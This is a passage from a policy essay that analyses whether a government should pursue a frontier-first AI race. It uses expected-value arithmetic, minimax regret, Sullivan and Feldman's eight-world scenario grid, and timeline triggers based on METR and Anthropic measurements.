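| Lead less likely to be decisive and lasting (d = 0.5) | 10 | 8 | 100% |
| Rival not racing (q = 0.05) | 4 | 8 | Never pays |
| Strategy twice as dangerous (r = 0.08) | 16 | 16 | Never pays |
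| Strategy adds no danger (r = 0) | 16 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Strategy makes catastrophe less likely (r = −0.02) | 16 | −4 | 10% |

Doubling the opportunity cost doubles the confidence a government needs. Changes to d, q and r can change it by much more, because they affect a fairly small difference between two larger numbers. If d falls to 0.5, a government has to be certain that superintelligence is near just to break even. A government could arrive at a figure that low without being sceptical. If it is 70% sure that a lead would be decisive, and 70% sure that a decisive lead would last, d is 0.49 and the strategy never breaks even.

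If the rival isn't racing, the country would probably win anyway, so the strategy adds little to its chances. With q at 0.05 and the danger unchanged, the strategy has an expected loss even if superintelligence is certain to arrive soon. That loss rises from 3 when s is 25% to 6 when s is 100%, because the government is then sure to run the added risk.

Belief in short timelines is therefore not enough to justify the strategy. A higher s makes both the prize and the danger more likely, so it cannot turn a bad bet into a good one. Even when the bet is good, s matters less than its prominence in the debate suggests. With the original numbers, a government that is 25% confident can accept up to 4 percentage points of added risk, while one that is certain can accept only 7.

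The beliefs are also correlated. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* accepts that the risk of an AI takeover is higher if timelines are short. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that might motivate America to race also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. If new evidence of an intelligence explosion raised d from 0.8 to 0.9 and r from 0.04 to 0.08, the bracket would shrink from 8 to 2 and the break-even probability would rise from 25% to 100%. In that case, evidence that superintelligence was near would weaken the case for racing to it. Very short timelines can also reduce q, since a power station that takes five years to build doesn't help a country win a race that ends in two.

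### The danger a country would face anyway

The term r includes only the risk that the country's own choice adds. If a rival would build an equally dangerous system at the same time whatever the country did, r is zero, no matter how bad a catastrophe would be.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows how rivalry can lead a country to deploy AGI even when it expects a loss. Suppose deploying AGI costs 5 and has a 90% chance of going well, which brings the first country a prize of 20. It also has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which each country loses 200. The first country can expect 18 − 20 − 5 = −7. But if it waits and its rival deploys instead, it can expect −20, because it shares the danger and gets no prize. So it deploys. Tan calls such cases the "suicide region". A worse disaster makes the region larger, because each country suffers the same loss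 whoever deploys, so neither has more reason to wait.

Tan's argument depends on a rival that is already racing and will not stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. They also think a country that races makes its rival much more likely to race. A government has to include that effect in r. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% in a race and 4% otherwise, and the strategy raises the chance of a race from one in three to certainty. The risk of catastrophe then rises from 6% to 10%, and this increase of 4 percentage points is the r of 0.04 in the example.

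People who think a lead improves safety would make r negative. If the strategy lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, the break-even probability falls to 10%. The strategy would then be worthwhile even if q were 0.05, provided s was above 25%. Tan calls this added motive a "saviour premium". It equals the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the country's own chance of success and its rival's, so people who fear disaster most have the strongest reason to hurry, if they trust themselves more than their rival.

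Both governments can hold that belief, but they can't both be right. Using part of the lead to work on safety also reduces q. If that halved q to 0.1, the break-even probability would be about 17%.

### Invented values

Nobody can say what world domination or the loss of human control is worth, but the calculation doesn't require absolute values. A government only has to judge how W, C and k compare with one another, because multiplying all three by ten leaves the answer unchanged.

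With the original probabilities, the strategy can be worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be less than 3.5 times as bad as losing to the rival. A government that considers it ten times as bad should reject the strategy however near superintelligence is, unless it thinks the added risk is well below 2%. Most states would presumably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI, so C should at least be larger than W, though how much larger is open to dispute. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* describes it as conservative to treat doom as nine times as bad as winning is good. One commenter replied that winning could be as good as doom would be bad, if the winner got to use the resources of the whole reachable universe.

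Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of values. He argues that if only people alive today count, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. They are all going to die anyway, so developing superintelligence resembles risky surgery for a fatal condition. This argument supports getting superintelligence soon, but not getting it before China does, because a Chinese system could save the same people. Bostrom also advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers. The same applies to the example here, where the arithmetic is useful mainly for showing what a government must already believe when it says the strategy is worth it.

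### Very large stakes and small probabilities

Some supporters think the stakes are so high that the odds hardly matter. Vice President Dick Cheney reasoned similarly in November 2001, after a briefing about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, America had to "treat it as a certainty" in its response.

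By the formula, if W is 10,000 and C is 20,000 while k is still 2, the break-even probability falls from 25% to 0.25%, so even a government that thinks superintelligence very unlikely should race. But larger stakes don't change whether the bracket is positive. With these values and q at 0.05, the strategy still loses at every probability, and it loses far more than before. When the stakes are high, a government may not need to be confident about timing, but it becomes more important to be right about control and about the rival.

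They also make the result extremely sensitive to small errors. Nobody can estimate r to within one percentage point, and even if s is only 1%, an error of that size now changes the result by as much as the strategy's entire opportunity cost.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the 1% doctrine because responses to unlikely disasters can do great harm themselves. City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a review of his book, gives the example of closing America's borders in case a cargo ship is carrying a nuclear weapon. The closure might kill thousands of people by deepening poverty abroad. Sunstein accepts planning for the worst in a few cases, particularly where nobody can know the probability. Superintelligence may be such a case, but it has at least two worst outcomes, a hostile power with lasting dominance and a machine that nobody controls. Racing to prevent the first makes the second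 more likely.

Philosophers have found no comfortable rule for bets on a tiny chance of an enormous gain. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, then offers a hundred years at slightly lower odds, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such bets must accept these reckless gambles, sometimes refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

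One way to avoid recklessness is to cap the value of any outcome. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that such caps are plausible for many goods, but a cap on W is easier to defend. Dominating the world is worth a great deal to a state that fears being dominated, but hardly a million times as much as being secure and prosperous. The puzzle also concerns minute probabilities, and a government might reasonably put s at 20% or 30% on the evidence of 2026. At those odds, ordinary weighing of gains and losses works well enough.

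### Choosing without probabilities

A government might not trust any figure for s. Sarma and colleagues warn that experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the matter, so waiting for a consensus won't work. Economists call a situation deeply uncertain when nobody can assign a particular probability distribution to the possibilities (*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, 2025).

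One rule for such situations, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't help here, because either strategy could end in catastrophe. Under a less conservative rule, minimax regret, the decision-maker works out how much worse each option does than the best available option in each scenario, then picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. The table applies minimax regret to the example, with k at 2 throughout.

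| Scenario | Regret from frontier-first | Regret from balanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence not near | 2 | 0 |
| Near, strategy adds no danger (q = 0.2, r = 0) | 0 | 14 |
| Near, rival not racing (q = 0.05, r = 0.04) | 6 | 0 |
| Near, rival not racing, strategy very dangerous (q = 0.05, r = 0.1) | 18 | 0 |

With only the first three scenarios, the maximum regret is 6 for frontier-first and 14 for the balanced strategy, so the rule favours frontier-first. Adding the fourth raises frontier-first's maximum regret to 18, and the rule then favours the balanced strategy. The government doesn't have to estimate probabilities to use this rule, but it can change the result by choosing which scenarios to include.

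Climate researchers face the same difficulty but have better material to work with. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests policies against 100 model structures built from published research. Strategists have no comparable collection of models of superintelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also points out that decision theory deals with "known unknowns", so no rule of this kind protects a government from a scenario it failed to imagine. Still, minimax regret is a useful check on advisers who consider only one way of being wrong, since an adviser who lists the regrets of falling behind should also have to list the regrets of racing.

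### Whose interests count

W measures one country's gain, much of which is another country's loss. If America and China counted equally, the winner's gain would largely cancel out, while a catastrophe would hurt both. In Tan's formal version of the second point, a planner acting for both countries would count the losses from ruin twice, so even a country that fully counts its own losses deploys too early.

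In the example, counting the catastrophe twice raises the expected harm from 8 to 16. The strategy could then help the two countries as a whole only if a win by the right one left them jointly better off by more than 100, which is the whole value of victory to the winner. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would mean lasting tyranny for billions of people might accept this, but it is a claim about what is good for the world, which national self-interest alone doesn't support. American allies would share the full danger of a catastrophe and might get little of the prize, so a bet that looks good to the United States could look bad to Britain or Japan.

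*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing for AGI. It finds that above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A country's companies might therefore keep racing even if their government didn't.

### Matters of degree

Governments choose how much of each frontier-first policy to adopt, but the formula treats the policies as a single package to accept or reject. The first extra billion dollars usually does more for a country's chances than the fiftieth. Each policy also has its own q, r and k, and the average for the package can hide large differences between policies.

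Suppose d is 0.8, and better laboratory security raises the chance of winning by five percentage points at a cost of 0.2, without raising the chance of catastrophe. It is worthwhile if the probability that superintelligence is near is above 5%. Giving data centres priority for electricity might add three points to the chance of winning, also without raising the chance of catastrophe, but cost 1.5. The probability would then have to be above about 63%. Skipping safety tests might cost nothing and add two points to both the chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe. In that case it would not be worthwhile even for a government certain that superintelligence will arrive next year.

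## Policies that hold up across several futures

A government that can't agree on the odds of superintelligence can still compare how each policy would turn out if superintelligence came soon and if it didn't. Some would be useful either way, so it can adopt those without settling the argument. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems in the US government, set out a method for finding such policies in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026).

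### Eight futures

Sullivan and Feldman start from three questions. Will AI progress to superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", levelling off for a long time and remaining much better at coding, say, than at judgement or physical work? Can followers copy a breakthrough easily, or do they need hardware, data and expertise that are hard to reproduce? Is China racing to the frontier, or concentrating on adoption and planning to imitate? Two possible answers to each question give eight futures, which Sullivan and Feldman call worlds.

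| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Policy it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Reachable | Hard | Racing | Consider a Manhattan-style programme; tighten chip controls as far as possible; protect weights and data centres; explore mutual restraint |
| Two | Reachable | Hard | Not racing | Keep research spending high without an emergency programme; guard the lead; go slower where safety requires it; give allies secure access |
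| Three | Reachable | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier while strengthening cyber, biological and military defences; work with China to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states |
| Four | Reachable | Easy | Not racing | Either hold back from a major push or use a brief lead to build defences; invest in robotics; spread American systems abroad |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry steadily; adopt AI quickly at home and export it; keep chip controls |
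| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use the lead to improve medicine, education and industry; concentrate on safety; share AI selectively |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Match China's pace of innovation; finance exports; publish or license safe models; rely less on chip controls |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Let expected revenue guide investment; make American and allied systems the global standard |

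Sullivan and Feldman would consider a Manhattan-style programme only in World One, and even there they write only that America "might have to consider" it. If China isn't racing and can't catch up quickly, America doesn't need one. If copying is easy, a single national project adds little security, because others will soon have whatever it builds. Sullivan and Feldman leave open whether to put all the work in one organisation, which is easier to guard, or to keep several laboratories competing, which might be faster.

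World One could be quite unlikely even if none of its three conditions is. Suppose a government puts the chance that superintelligence is near at 30%, that catching up is hard at 40% and that China is racing at 30%. If these conditions were independent, the chance of all three would be less than 4%. But an intelligence explosion would leave followers further behind and give Beijing more reason to race. If the other two chances each rise to 60% when superintelligence is near, the chance of all three is about 11%. High stakes can justify acting on odds like that, but only if the programme itself adds little danger.

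### Choosing a base case and hedging

Sullivan and Feldman's procedure begins with a base case, the world that officials think most likely. Officials check whether each proposed policy makes sense there. Next they look at the worlds where America would be most exposed, World One above all, and ask what could prevent or soften the worst outcomes, even if those worlds seem unlikely. Finally, they hedge by favouring policies that work in many worlds or that they can reverse, and by identifying those that would do harm if the base case were wrong.

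Sullivan and Feldman also want a plan ready for each of the eight worlds. Intelligence agencies would track how fast frontier AI advances, how quickly others copy new capabilities and where China invests, and would update the odds of each world as these change.

For example, a government might take World Eight as its base case, in which progress is bounded, copying is easy and China is not racing, and treat World One as the danger to guard against.

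A crash programme would be a poor choice if breakthroughs spread quickly, because America would pay for advances that everyone soon shared. It would also be hard to reverse once the government had signed long contracts, moved scientists and chips into one project and alarmed Beijing. But preparing for a programme is much cheaper than starting one. Officials could draft the legal orders, choose sites and decide which laboratories would take part. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives the president broad power to direct industry for national defence.

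Chip controls do a great deal of good in World One and little in World Eight. Where copying is easy, they still delay China somewhat if it relies on theft or distillation, but they are nearly useless if it has good chips of its own. A government can lift a control in a day but can't get back chips already sold, which is a reason to be slow to loosen controls on the best ones. However, controls also encourage China to build a chip industry that will remain after they end. Sullivan is not a neutral judge of the controls, as he was in office when America introduced them.

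Protecting model weights looks better on both counts. Sullivan and Feldman think secrecy brings little benefit if progress is bounded and copying is easy, and they might then favor publishing safe versions of important systems. But a government that has protected weights can still allow their release later, while nobody can recall weights that have been stolen. Good security also makes catching up harder, so it can help a lead last where copying would otherwise be easy. The main drawbacks are slower research and fewer foreign scientists. These are easier to justify for the weights and the most valuable training methods than for test results, which legislators and allied governments need to see.

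Subsidised adoption suits the base case best. It is also useful in World One, where a superintelligence would be worth more to an army and a civil service that already knew how to use AI. Annual subsidies are easy to end in principle, although the firms receiving them will lobby to keep them. The greater risk is subsidising the wrong thing, since a subsidy for a particular model may be worthless in two years, while staff training and better data will help with whatever model comes next. Exports also create a security risk, because each foreign data centre running an American model is another place where thieves could steal the weights.

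Several other investments are useful in almost every world. Sullivan and Feldman list compute, energy, robotics, basic research, skilled people and close cooperation with allies, and they treat managing AI's risks as a source of stability. The list is sensible but expensive, and a government can't make everything on it the top priority. Even if it knows that a policy is useful in seven worlds, it still has to work out how much to spend on it.

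### Preparing too little or too much

A common argument is that a government should prepare for early arrival because preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues compare the two mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government isn't ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and America could lose ground to better-organised countries. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, the government will have hired technical staff and built testing laboratories earlier than it had to, but both will have been useful anyway.

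The harms of preparing too much are harder to see. A badly designed rule can drive out small companies while large ones can afford to comply. Restrictions on AI tools can also hinder people who use them for defence, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. The case for preparing also has no clear limit, since an advocate can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

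Sarma and colleagues accept the argument outright only for security and safety measures, such as testing whether a model can help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They think these measures should be based on the shorter plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building a testing system too early.

A government can justify a testing laboratory because it is cheap, useful whenever superintelligence arrives, and unlikely to cause a disaster. The same reasoning doesn't support a crash programme, which costs far more, loses much of its purpose if superintelligence arrives late, and could make a catastrophe more likely. A government can therefore prepare seriously for short timelines without racing to build superintelligence.

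Sarma and colleagues separate policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. The first group includes building technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. Support for research and talent should also be steady, because programmes take years to mature and stopping and restarting them is wasteful.

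By contrast, a government that imposes strict near-term safety requirements is assuming that powerful AI is close, while one that waits to see what happens to jobs is assuming that it isn't. Sarma and colleagues would base most help for workers on observed job losses and wages, but they warn that governments need years to prepare retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance. A government that began preparing only when the losses appeared would leave people unprotected during the worst of them.

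Defence planners already do something similar. They disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they plan for one anyway.

### Two triggers for a rethink

Governments whose policies depend on a timeline need a way to tell when to change them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise plans based on long timelines if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects by themselves, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Public evidence suggests that neither had happened by early December 2026, but that AI systems were close to meeting the software condition.

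In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued from METR's November update, models would reach two-week tasks around March 2027 and four-week tasks around the end of June.

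The estimates are rough. METR usually measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a model that reaches two weeks still fails half of its two-week tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, or from less than a working day to more than a week and a half of work. Even so, progress has been fast by the standards of people who study it. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a one-in-five chance to anything above about 40 hours, roughly a working week.

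The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were almost as easy for AI as those that take two, so moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Officials should therefore not extend a trend from the years when models were in that easier range.

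A real multiweek project also involves decisions that no automatic test can score. In their November update, for example, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI may therefore soon be able to complete a precisely specified month-long project but still be unable to decide which projects are worth doing.

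For research, the best public figure is about half of the trigger. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code, but an engineer who decides what to build and asks Claude to write it is still leading the work.

The share of research that AI leads may be a poor measure of how much AI speeds research up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Its estimate of the speed-up ranges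 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. If the central estimate is right, Claude must be greatly speeding up work that people still lead, and a government that watched only the 50% mark would miss this.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double a company's overall rate of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so the company might need to improve them two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding those algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest improvements get used up faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.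 The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

A government may also learn only months later that a company has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, which is long enough at the current rate for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. Officials who rely on METR's public assessment also know less than METR did, because of Anthropic's redactions.

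Regular measurements from every leading company would help. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies report how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how they divide their compute. The company plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations check the figures. But one company's figures can't show what its competitors are doing, and companies could define "leading" in different ways.

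Sarma and colleagues advise against treating the triggers as automatic trip wires. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. But without an automatic response, officials may keep discussing each milestone and do nothing. A government could avoid both problems by committing to a review with a fixed deadline and leaving its response open.

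### The limits of hedging

Events may move too quickly for a government that hedges. The AI Futures Project pushed its forecasts back during 2025, then moved them sharply forward after METR's report on Anthropic. Less than three months before that change, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They published quickly, warned of possible errors and relied mainly on one report about one company. But if they are right, AI might pass both triggers and automate research within the same year.

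A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. With six months' warning, a government could tighten an export rule, but it probably couldn't secure a laboratory against a foreign intelligence service or build a large power plant. It has to begin slow preparations like these before the trigger. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would come too late on the shortest timelines, and conclude that governments should start at once with the quick ones.

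Very short timelines don't justify the crash programme, because much of what it built would also arrive too late. Based on their own forecast, Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down instead, partly because they expect that developers won't be able to make a superintelligent system safe and that China could steal the recipe for training it.

Measures that are thought safe can also provoke a rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, write in their Time article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that America might threaten sabotage whether or not China could control the AI it was building. Beijing could reason the same way and might see tighter security at American laboratories as preparation for a secret project.

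A rival might misread a hedge as a threat, which is a reason to choose hedges carefully and explain them. Better protection against hackers gives America no new way to attack China, and officials can describe its purpose without revealing how it works. A plan for a crash programme is riskier, since Beijing might not believe it was only a plan. American officials could also propose common tests for dangerous capabilities to Beijing, which would help both governments however quickly AI progressed.

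Forecasts can change what they predict, too. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip makers planned around it because any that fell behind would lose business, and this helped make the prediction true. An official forecast that superintelligence is near could likewise draw money into AI and persuade Beijing to race, so a government that announces World One as its base case makes World One more likely. Sullivan and Feldman think official statements about AI leadership may affect companies and investors even more than money from Congress does.

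Measurements can have the same problem. Meta once entered a public ranking with a specially tuned version of a model that differed substantially from the version it released. If crossing 50% brought new rules, a company would have a reason to count its research differently. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how timelines would change if Washington negotiated a slowdown or doubled its spending. The answers would still be uncertain, but officials could see how their choices affected the forecast.

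Yes-or-no questions also hide intermediate cases, as Sullivan and Feldman admit. China has been about seven months behind on average. Catching up is hard if America wants to use its lead for hacking, which it could do in that time, but easy if it wants to build a missile shield, which would take longer. Some Chinese companies are aiming for superintelligence while the state concentrates on adoption, so whether China is racing has no single answer. Sullivan and Feldman recommend attaching probabilities to each question, which helps when the answer is uncertain but not when the question combines several different things.

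Other planners divide the future differently. CFG's *The future of AI* uses five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter, a period in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. RAND has another set of eight, built around whether AGI development is centralised or spread among many developers, which Sullivan and Feldman's grid leaves out. Adding every important question would soon make planning impossible, because five questions with three answers each produce 243 futures.

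The grid doesn't separate a superintelligence that people can control from one they can't, and adding that distinction would still be worth the trouble. Sullivan and Feldman would distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence once it was clearly within reach, but by then a government might already have started its crash programme. The distinction matters most in World One, the only world where they would consider such a programme.
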